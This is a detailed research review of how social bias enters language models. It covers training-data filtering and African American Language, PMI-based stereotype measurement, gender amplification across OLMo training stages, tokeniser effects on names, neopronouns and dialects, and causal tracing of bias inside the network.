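The most detailed study of writing missing from training text concerns African American Language (AAL). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open collections of training text with a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles the English of Black Twitter users. They counted a document as AAL if the classifier gave AAL as its most likely label.

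| Collection | Documents examined | Share labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | 8 million | 0.03% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 140 million | 0.08% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million (sample) | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, has the smallest share of African American Language (AAL), and RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, has the largest. All the shares are tiny compared with the Black share of the US population, but the comparison is loose because not all Black Americans speak AAL and many who do write in mainstream English online.

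The counts are rough. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics or computing checked 1,054 texts from C4. They found features of AAL in only 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and others were in different varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole. The classifier can also miss AAL in a document that is mostly in mainstream English.

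Even the texts with real features of AAL were often a poor guide to how people speak. The annotators judged 51% of them unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and the others included advertisements in which companies imitated AAL. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The team regards this as an underestimate because the search misses altered spellings, although a match that short can also be a coincidence. Lyrics are an important part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in that style.

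The annotators also rated 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to produce. These ratings are much less reliable than the judgements about authorship. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.62 for whether a native speaker had written the text, but 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping. The team had left both terms undefined to capture the annotators' personal views.

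### From banned words to quality scores

The makers of C4 removed every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms. According to Dodge and colleagues, this blocklist removed 8% of pages but 21% of tokens, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Only 31% of the removed documents they sampled were largely sexual, and pages that mentioned sexual orientation had the highest risk of removal. Deas and colleagues found that the blocklist removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language (AAL). Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common AAL feature before filtering but was much rarer afterwards.

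Developers have since turned largely to quality classifiers like the Olmo team's. To build one, they collect a reference set of writing they consider good and a second set of random web pages. They then train a classifier to tell the two apart. A simple version computes

$$q(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_d)}},$$

where $\mathbf{x}_d$ is a list of numbers that represents the words in document $d$, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are weights learned from the two sets. The developers keep the document if $q(d)$ reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose two pages explain the same medical procedure correctly. One reads like an encyclopaedia, and the expression in brackets comes to 1. The other is chatty, and the expression comes to −1. Their scores are 0.73 and 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 discards the chatty page even though its facts are just as good.

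The choice of reference set therefore determines whose writing counts as good. For its PaLM model, Google used Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The Olmo team's reference set instead included chatbot conversations and forum answers. Instead of using a reference set, the FineWeb-Edu team had Llama 3 grade pages for educational value and trained a smaller model to imitate its grades.

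Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how much this choice matters. They trained two filters, each with 50,000 good documents and 50,000 random ones, and changed only the source of the good documents. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences that mentioned people, and the one based on OpenWebText removed 45%. They also tried word lists and toxicity classifiers, which flag insults or sexual language. The table gives the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

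| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier from Dolma | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Quality, based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality, based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The filters that target harmful language removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but the quality filters removed mentions of men more often and cut far more text. Women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The blocklist would lower this to 21.2%, whereas the OpenWebText filter would raise it to 24.7%. The harm to women that the study emphasizes therefore occurs only with word lists and toxicity classifiers. Among Western women, the occupation those filters removed most often was pornographic actor.

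A quality filter is a poor substitute for a toxicity filter. The filter based on OpenWebText kept 69.3% of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, but only 55% of all sentences.

Filters for harmful language also differ in which groups they affect most. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four filters on 72,659 sentences that at least one of them had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs had flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively, and Dolma's classifier had flagged the two groups of sentences at similar rates. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages do not show how much of all writing about transgender people a filter would remove. Two linguistics students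 would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences in a smaller set, but the researchers had chosen that set to contain many sentences that some filters flagged and others did not.

### How 16 filters treat AAL

Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on texts from RedPajama-v2. They compared 235,490 documents that their classifier had labelled as African American Language (AAL), with a probability of at least 0.8, to an equal number labelled as White Mainstream English, the variety usual in American classrooms and newspapers. After putting the scores on a common scale, they found that 13 of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the AAL texts. These included language filters, which are only meant to recognise English.

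Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference for good writing, but other filters that relied partly on Wikipedia did penalise AAL. The use of a formal reference set therefore does not by itself determine whether a filter penalises AAL.

The annotators' check of C4 weakens this comparison. They found features of AAL in less than a third of the texts with an AAL probability of 0.8 or more. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, many of the supposed AAL documents were keyword lists and similar fragments, which a filter has good reason to reject. The average scores also don't show how many documents each filter would discard, since that depends on the threshold.

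Another experiment compared tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcribed conversations with AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the conversations over both other sources, and 12 favoured tweets over lyrics. The filters would therefore often keep the most natural speech, but the web contains few transcripts of it. The experiment included no matching texts in mainstream English, so it cannot confirm the penalty found in RedPajama-v2. The evidence that the C4 blocklist removed AAL disproportionately is stronger than the evidence about the size of any penalty in newer filters.

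Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, do not describe how the developers filtered harmful text, so outsiders cannot test those filters in the same way.

### Training text written by models

Developers increasingly add text written by other models to training data, and such text made up more than half of the mid-training data for Olmo 3. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examines whether this kind of text carries stereotypes. It recreates part of a well-known dataset for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Workers on the original dataset read photo captions and wrote three sentences for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. Proebsting and Poliak gave almost the same instructions to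 GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, and obtained 133,629 training pairs from each.

They then looked for stereotypes with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of the lift measure used in StereoTales. If "woman" appears in 10% of sentences, "knitting" in 0.1% and both in 0.05%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. The lift is 5, and the PMI is ln 5, or about 1.6.

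In the human-written sentences, words such as "mascara" and "knitting" were associated with women, and "wrestling" and "compete" with men. The models' sentences showed much the same pattern. GPT-4's linked women with baking and shopping and men with suits and football, while Mistral's linked "woman" with cradling a baby and "men" with boxing. But some sentences from both Llama and Mistral associated "woman" with "scientist". Results for race and age were unclear. One likely reason is that the models' sentences mentioned race much less often than the human-written ones did. Replacing human text with model text could therefore make racial groups rarer in a dataset while keeping its gender stereotypes.

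The models also repeated themselves. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurred more than 10,000 times in its part of the data. All three models date from 2023, and the study used one prompt and did not filter their output. Developers usually check and filter such data, so these results show what can enter a training set without those checks.

### Why text about intersecting groups is scarcer

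A group defined by two attributes is almost always rarer in a text collection than either of the larger groups it belongs to. Suppose 1% of documents mention one attribute, such as a disability, and 1% mention another, such as a religion. If the two are independent, the share that mentions both is

$$0.01\times 0.01=0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. In a collection of a billion documents, 10 million mention each attribute but only 100,000 mention both. Adding a third attribute with the same frequency leaves 1,000. Even these documents may not describe anyone who belongs to all the groups, since a page can mention a disabled man and a Muslim woman in separate paragraphs.

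Scarcity also makes the contexts less reliable. If a word appears in one of every thousand documents about a group, it will occur in about 10,000 documents for a single attribute but in about 100 for the pair. Chance alone typically shifts the first count by about 1% and the second by about 10%, so a few unusual websites can have much more influence on how the text portrays the smaller group.

Demographic attributes are rarely independent. Some occur together more often than they would by chance, but people with both attributes can never outnumber those with the rarer one. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's counts, women made up 21.5% of the mentions in an average sample and post-colonial people 16.1%. If the two were independent, there would have been about 4,410 mentions of post-colonial women. There were 5,292, which is 20% more, but Western men still had 16 times as many. Filtering did not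 cause this shortage. Post-colonial women made up 4.1% of mentions in the unfiltered text, a share that would stay the same after the C4 blocklist and rise to 4.7% after the OpenWebText filter.

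## How a model learns stereotypes from word statistics

During pre-training, a model gets better at predicting its text by matching the frequencies in it, including how often words for a social group occur with particular jobs, traits and actions. Suppose that in the training text "she" follows the words "the nurse said that" 80% of the time and "he" follows them 20% of the time. If the model gives "she" the probability $p$ and "he" the rest, its average loss at that point is

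$$-0.8\ln p-0.2\ln(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when $p$ is 0.8. An even split raises it to 0.69, and a probability of 0.95 raises it to 0.64. Training therefore discourages the model from treating the two pronouns equally, but also from exaggerating the difference. The same is true of any context $c$. If $q(w\mid c)$ is the frequency with which word $w$ comes next in the training text, the average loss

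$$-\sum_w q(w\mid c)\log p(w\mid c)$$

is smallest when $p(w\mid c)=q(w\mid c)$ for every word. The reason for a frequency makes no difference to the loss. "She" may be common after "nurse" because most nurses are women, because writers assume that they are, or because writers find some nurses more worth mentioning than others.

Most long passages occur only once, so a model cannot copy their frequencies and has to generalise from similar passages. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of more than 1,400 model checkpoints with three quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of its context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models gave to words. The predictions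 mostly followed the frequencies of single words early in training, and those of longer and longer sequences later. This shift occurred in models of three designs.

The study did not measure bias directly, because its test sentences contained no capitalised words after the first, which excludes most names, nationalities and religions. But a stereotype in text is also a pattern of word frequencies, and a model can learn it without any special mechanism. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* cites several studies which found that much simpler programs, which represent words only by the words that appear near them, produce associations like those of people who take the Implicit Association Test.

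### Where text departs from the facts

Frequencies in text differ from those in the world partly because people seldom write down what everyone takes for granted. This is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples from earlier work: writers rarely mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias is why models distinguish likely from unlikely events less well than possible from impossible ones.

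The same habit can distort descriptions of people. A writer may specify "male nurse" but see no need to write "female nurse", so "male" could appear directly before "nurse" more often than "female" does, even though most nurses are women.

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared mentions of diseases in online text with the real distribution of cases. Words for women were too common near HIV/AIDS and too rare near rheumatoid arthritis. Words for Hispanic people were too rare near almost every disease, especially tuberculosis. However, GPT-4's estimate of the Hispanic share of tuberculosis cases was well above the Hispanic share of tuberculosis mentions in the text. The comparison is indirect because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but it suggests that a model's answers do not always reflect how often words occur near each other.

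Larger models may depend less on such local patterns. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models amplify reporting bias. In this study, very large models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM overcame some of it. Better factual knowledge can correct a model's answers about colour, but it does not remove prejudice from the text that the model has learned to predict.

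### Measuring association with PMI

A common word occurs near almost everything, so a count of how often two words occur together does not show whether they are associated. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of lift, corrects for this. With base-2 logarithms, it is

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}.$$

Here $P(u)$ is the share of passages that contain word $u$, and $P(u,v)$ is the share that contain both $u$ and $v$. For example, a collection of 1 million passages might contain "she" in 100,000 passages, "he" in 200,000, and each of three occupations in 1,000. If pronouns and occupations occurred independently, on average 100 of each occupation's 1,000 passages would contain "she" and 200 would contain "he".

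| Occupation | Passages with "she" | Passages with "he" | PMI with "she" | PMI with "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 300 | 150 | 1.58 | −0.42 | 2.00 |
| Clerk | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer | 50 | 250 | −1.00 | 0.32 | −1.32 |

"Nurse" occurs with "she" three times as often as expected, which gives a PMI of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58. "Clerk" has no association with either pronoun, but a model that matched these frequencies would still produce "he" for a clerk twice as often as "she", because "he" is twice as common in the collection. A model can therefore learn both a stereotype about an occupation and a general shortage of women in the text, and the difference in PMI measures only the stereotype.

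PMI is unreliable for rare words. If chance predicts that 0.1 passages contain both words and one such passage exists, the PMI is 3.32, higher than any value in the table.

### From training text to output in 220 occupations

Thaler and colleagues compared the shares of men and women in the training text of OLMo 7B with those in its output. The Allen Institute trained the model on Dolma, an open collection of text. For each of 220 occupations, the team retrieved 100,000 documents and counted gendered words such as "he" and "mother" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations occurred more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the largest female share, at 84.8%.

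The team then gave the base model and two instruction-tuned versions 23 prompts per occupation, such as the opening "On a typical day, the plumber". They generated 50 responses to each prompt at each of four decoding settings, more than 3 million texts in total, and kept only those whose gendered words all referred to the same gender.

To measure bias amplification, they averaged the change in women's share over all occupations $O$:

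$$A=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}(G_o-T_o).$$

$G_o$ is the female share of the generated texts about occupation $o$, and $T_o$ is the female share of mentions of that occupation in the training text. If women make up 30% of the training mentions of lawyers and 22% of the generated lawyers, the change is −8 percentage points. Because most occupations already leaned male, a negative average usually means the imbalance has grown.

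The team also measured how far each occupation was from an even gender split. A distance of 0.25, for example, means that one gender has 75% and the other 25%.

| | Average change in women's share (percentage points) | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | – | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B, base model | −8.5 | 0.35 |
| OLMo 7B SFT, after instruction tuning | +10.5 | 0.21 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct, after preference training as well | +27.1 | 0.25 |

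The base model reduced women's share in every sector except cleaning, where it rose by 2.7 points. The largest drop was 15.7 points, in farming, fishing and forestry. OLMo 7B Instruct was as far from an even split as the training text, but it over-represented women in most occupations. An audit that reported only the distance from an even split would miss this reversal.

Across occupations, women's share in the training text correlated strongly with their share in the base model's output, regardless of prompt type or decoding setting. The correlation was only low to moderate in the instruction-tuned models. Correlation does not measure amplification, because it would be perfect even if women's share were exactly 8 points lower in the output than in the training text for every occupation.

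Thaler and colleagues also compared women's shares in Dolma and in the base model's output with US labour statistics. In most occupations, women made up a smaller share of the mentions in Dolma than of the workforce, and their share in the model's output was smaller still. Current US employment therefore does not fully explain the text's male lean, though some of the difference may arise because web pages also describe other countries and earlier decades.

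The amplification is less certain than the correlation. The team counted individual words in the training text, but in the output they counted whole texts and discarded those that mentioned both genders. Suppose each text had two gendered words, each with an independent 30% chance of being female. Then 9% of texts would have only female words and 49% only male ones, so women's share of the remaining texts would be about 16% instead of 30%. Real texts are often about one person, whose pronouns agree, so the true effect must be smaller, but it could still account for some of the 8.5 points.

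A newer model from the same family shows the opposite tendency. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the OLMo 3 7B base model write about workers whose gender the prompt did not state. In nearly all of 84 occupations, women made up a larger share of the model's workers than of actual workers in US labour statistics. The researchers did not examine the pre-training data, so the cause is unknown. The two studies also used different prompts and methods of identifying gender.

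A model can write about more women overall and still give men and women stereotypically different jobs. In a closer study of 15 occupations across the base model and its post-trained versions, the odds that a secretary was a woman were about eight times those for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

Gadhia and colleagues also found that counts of gendered words do not account for OLMo 3's shift toward female characters after instruction tuning. Tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31, which would turn an even split into about 70% women. But female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the tuning data, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Thaler and colleagues had suggested that more balanced tuning data explained the rise in women's share in their models, although 61% of the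 gendered associations in those data were male.

### Changing the word counts

A correlation with word counts could also come from something else in the same documents, such as first names or descriptions of personality. The pronoun-swapping experiments on Pythia and OLMo 2 give stronger evidence. In OLMo 2, the bias fell for both typically male and typically female jobs. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped every matching pronoun in a document, whether or not it referred to the worker, so their experiment tested the effect of words appearing in the same document rather than the effect of statements about workers.

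*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) describes how researchers pre-trained BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia sentences and copies with the genders swapped. When they later trained the models for a specific task, those that had seen the swapped sentences were slower to relearn gendered associations.

An experiment on facts suggests that direct co-occurrence only partly explains what a model learns. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that OLMo 2 had learned at a particular point in training, such as the capital of France. They then replaced the documents from just before that point that contained both terms, in this case "Paris" and "France". Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of guessing the most common answer. It fell to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either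 term. Those documents made up 17% to 44% of the text.

The model may have learned the rest from earlier documents or through indirect links between words. If models also learn stereotypes through indirect links, deleting sentences that link women with nursing would not be enough to remove that stereotype, because the model could still connect women with caring and caring with nurses.

### When stereotypes appear during training

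Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, at 92 checkpoints from the start of training to the finished assistant. They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs. The untrained model favoured the stereotyped sentence in 46.1% of pairs. That share rose to 54.9% after 10,000 steps, 58.1% after 130,000 and 59.7% at the end of pre-training, after 1.9 million steps. Nearly two-thirds of the total rise came in the first 10,000 steps, or 0.5% of pre-training. The team concluded that the model acquired its bias within the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pre-training. Overall scores changed little in mid-training and post-training.

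These figures also show a problem with treating 50% as neutral. An untrained model has random parameters and no stereotypes, yet its scores ranged from 20.7% for religion to 56.9% for gender, probably because the paired sentences differ in length and wording. Pre-training moved the religion score 22.5 points towards stereotypes, to 43.2%, which would usually be read as a slight lean against them. The gender score rose by only 7.8 points, but at 64.7% it looks much worse.

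Bias increased at about the same time as general language ability. Across the pre-training checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.90 with the model's ability to predict the last word of a story passage. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because any two measures that rise early and then level off will be correlated.

Comparing individual test sentences is more informative. One pair calls the people of Italy "lazy" in one version and "diligent" in the other. For each pair, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the group word and each description appeared within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's training text. They then subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped one. If the model learns from these associations, it should prefer the stereotype more strongly when the difference is larger.

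Word frequency and sentence length could create the same pattern, so the team ranked the pairs on each measure, removed the part of the ranking that these two factors could predict, and correlated what was left. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. It was also positive for most types of bias when each was tested separately, so gender alone did not produce the result.

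Together with the retraining experiments, this is strong evidence that word associations in the training text are a source of stereotypes. They may not be the only source, since a correlation can be reliably positive and still leave much of the variation unexplained. The counts also ignore meaning, so an article that criticises the stereotype of lazy Italians adds to the association as much as one that repeats it.

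### Random seeds and data recipes

If word associations in the training text are a source of bias, changing the text should change the bias. To detect this, researchers have to allow for differences between random seeds. In the ten Pythia models, these differences came to about 4 points on CrowS-Pairs overall and 19 points for physical appearance.

Chance could explain the whole 19-point range, because only 72 pairs concern physical appearance. The lowest-scoring model favoured the stereotype in 33 of them and the highest-scoring in 47. If each model had an independent 57% chance of favouring the stereotype in each pair, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, close to the measured 5.9. The result therefore does not show that stereotypes about appearance are unusually sensitive to the seed.

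Nor can developers reduce bias reliably by picking a good seed. The model closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

Yahia and colleagues next compared 25 models from DataDecide, a series in which developers varied the training data but kept the design and amount of training the same. Each model has about 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The training datasets included Dolma with one source removed, mixtures of Dolma with a collection of filtered web pages called DCLM-Baseline, and more strictly filtered data. All 25 models favoured stereotypes overall on both tests.

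| Training data | CrowS-Pairs (%) | StereoSet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Dolma without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Dolma without FLAN, a set of instructions with answers | 55.3 | 61.4 |
| 25% Dolma, 75% DCLM-Baseline | 58.6 | 63.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% for educational value | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% for educational value | 52.0 | 60.0 |

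Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. The mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher on StereoSet than either collection alone. Keeping only the top 10% of pages by general quality raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one collection and lowered it by 1.9 points on DCLM-Baseline.

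Many of these differences could be due to chance, because the comparison used only one model per recipe. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviations were 1.8 points across recipes and 1.2 across the Pythia seeds. On StereoSet, they were 1.1 and 0.8. If seeds cause as much variation in the DataDecide models, chance would explain about half of the variance between recipes. Removing Reddit changed the overall scores by +0.1 and −0.6 points, which is too little to interpret.

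Filtering for educational value is the clearest exception. Keeping the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.2 points, nearly twice the range across seeds. The milder filter had a smaller effect, and StereoSet scores also fell more with the stricter filter. But the result may not hold for other text, since a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, another educational selection, had close to average scores on both tests. Such filtering may also harm the groups it is meant to help, because FineWeb-Edu contains little African American Language (AAL).

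Medical text gives similarly mixed results. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) tested models trained on 89 billion tokens of healthcare text with questions about opioid prescriptions. These models overprescribed for American Indian and Middle Eastern patients, among others, and underprescribed for elderly people. Models trained on general web pages showed different patterns. Training on specialised text therefore did not remove bias, and the researchers found the differences between datasets and model designs often unpredictable.

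The evidence that word associations are a cause of stereotypes in models is stronger than the evidence on how developers can choose better data. The pronoun experiments changed a few specific associations and had a predictable effect on the matching test. A new data mix changes many associations at once, so its effect is harder to predict.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest that Yahia and colleagues studied has 13 billion parameters, and their seed and recipe comparisons used models with about 410 million and 1 billion. The finding on object colours suggests that much larger models may rely less on words that occur close together. The main tests are also old (2020 and 2021), and they compare sentence likelihoods instead of examining answers to users. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, but the smaller models often kept choosing the same answer letter, which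 can produce a bias score near zero even in a model that favours stereotypes on the other tests.

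## Effects of tokenisers, network structure, compression and decoding

The comparisons of random seeds and data recipes kept the network design the same. Developers can also keep the data the same and change the network or the software around it. In debates about bias, "architecture" loosely covers four such choices: the tokeniser, the design and size of the network, the compression of the finished model, and the decoding rule.

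The evidence on these choices is uneven. Compression and decoding come after training, so researchers can easily vary them in an existing model. Testing a new tokeniser or network design usually requires training a new model, and few studies have done that on identical data. Comparing Llama with Qwen doesn't isolate the effects of design, because the two families also differ in their training text.

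### How tokenisers split first names

A tokeniser stops merging characters when its vocabulary reaches a preset size, so rare names stay in pieces. It may store "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". The model then has to learn about the name "Emilee" from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Tokens that are themselves rare receive too few updates during training, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026).

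The effect of splitting a name into pieces is hard to separate from the effect of its rarity, since a rare name is split into more pieces and also appears in fewer training sentences. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by using the arbitrary size of the vocabulary. If a tokeniser stops at 32,000 merges, the last few strings to get a token are about as common as the first few that don't. Any jump in the model's predictions at the cut-off is therefore probably due to having a token.

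When a string had its own token, its characters received about 2.7 times as much probability in models with 850 million parameters, and up to about 17 times as much in models with under 100 million. The study covered vocabulary in general rather than names, and it measured an average effect near the cut-off for inclusion in the vocabulary, so the effect on a particular name could be larger or smaller.

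*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) tested names on the older models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. White and male names were the most likely to be single tokens. The researchers put 686 names into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled the model for each name. For "Nichelle", 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent" misled the model.

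These error patterns differed between Black and White women's names even when all the names were single tokens. Within one demographic group, they also differed between names split into fewer tokens and names split into more. Both race and tokenisation therefore seemed to affect them, although the results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2 than for BERT. The test could show that a model treated two sets of names differently, but not which set it treated worse.

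A later study, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), covers far more names and newer tokenisers. It ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through 12 tokenisers. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 64.8% of those associated with White men were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women.

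After the researchers adjusted for a name's length and its frequency in Florida, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. Compared with the odds for White names, the odds were 0.42 times as high for Black names and 1.55 times as high for Asian and Pacific Islander names. However, a name's frequency among Florida voters is a poor guide to its frequency in the text developers use to build tokenisers, so some of the remaining gap may reflect how often people in each group are written about.

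Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether splitting a name is associated with different treatment inside three models. They formed 200 pairs of names. The two names in each pair came from the same racial and gender group and had similar frequency and length, but one was a single token and the other was two or three. They put the names in prompts about fellowships, jobs, medical assessments and loans, and measured the probability of adjectives such as "excellent" and "lacking" at a middle layer of the network.

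Single-token names raised the probability of adjectives that suited the task by an average of 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points. In the medical prompts, these were words such as "worried" and "ill", so patients with single-token names attracted more concern. The effect was large in Qwen, small in Llama and mixed in Ministral. By the time the models produced their output, it had reversed for jobs and medical assessments. Nayeem and Rafiei also could not observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. Their results therefore don't show that people whose names are split into several tokens get worse decisions.

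Tokenisers raise a problem for audits that use names. Replacing "Emily" with a rarer name on a CV changes both the number of tokens and the social group that the name suggests, and either change could alter the score.

### New pronouns and dialects

Some nonbinary people use neopronouns, newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found that the most common type of tokeniser splits neopronouns into an average of 1.87 tokens, compared with 1.20 for forms of "he" and "she". For instance, the tokeniser keeps "her" as one token but splits "xir" into "x" and "ir".

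Four Pythia models received sentences that stated a person's pronouns and then left a gap for one of them. The models chose the right pronoun less than 1% of the time for people who used "xe", compared with 73% to 97% for "he" and 56% to 76% for "she".

They then gave each form of a neopronoun its own token and trained the models further on text that contained neopronouns. Accuracy reached 58.4%, compared with 14.1% after further training with the usual tokeniser. This is the best evidence that tokenisation itself can disadvantage a group, because they changed the tokens and measured the result.

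Token splitting explains only part of the models' difficulty with pronouns. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) cites results from an earlier benchmark in which models were right about 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for gender-neutral pronouns and 7.6% for neopronouns. "They" is among the most common words in English and has its own token, so splitting cannot explain the low score on gender-neutral pronouns. The models had probably seen few texts in which "they" refers to one named person.

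*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested a wider range of models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. Larger models and those with more post-training generally did better, but accuracy on neopronouns was still far below accuracy on "he" and "she". The models usually replaced a neopronoun with one of those two.

Tokenisers also split some dialects more than others. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared texts with the same meaning in several varieties of American and world English. African American Language (AAL) averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than Standard American English. Appalachian and Chicano English also took more, but Indian and Singaporean English took fewer.

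Models from every family tested, including GPT-5.5, reasoned less accurately when a question was in AAL. To test whether the tokeniser caused this, Yang made nine smaller models process the questions one character at a time, which removed the difference in how the tokeniser splits words. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall.

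The tokeniser therefore does not seem to cause the gap when the models are in use. It could still have contributed during training, because all nine models had learned from text split in the usual way. A different measurement suggests that the training text matters too. Yang calculated how training on each document would change a base model's parameters. The changes from two versions of one question, one in AAL and one in Standard American English, were less similar in direction than the changes from two unrelated documents in Standard American English.

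### Tracing bias inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers, called a state, for every token. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately.

Researchers look for bias in parts of a language model by changing one part and measuring the effect on the output. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) first applied this approach to gender bias. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". It gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5% after "The man said that". The researchers then kept the word "nurse" but set selected parts of the network to the values they would have had for "man".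 If the prediction moved towards "he", those parts carried some of the bias.

Yahia and colleagues used a later version of the method, known as causal tracing, on pairs of sentences from StereoSet. Each pair has the same group word but a different description, such as "lazy" or "diligent". The procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes both sentences normally, and the researchers save the state of every token at every layer.
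2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the group word, which makes the group hard for the model to identify.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. They repeat this for every token and layer.

In each run, they measure the preference $D$, which is the average log probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the anti-stereotyped one. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that one restored state brings back:

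$$\text{NIE}=\frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

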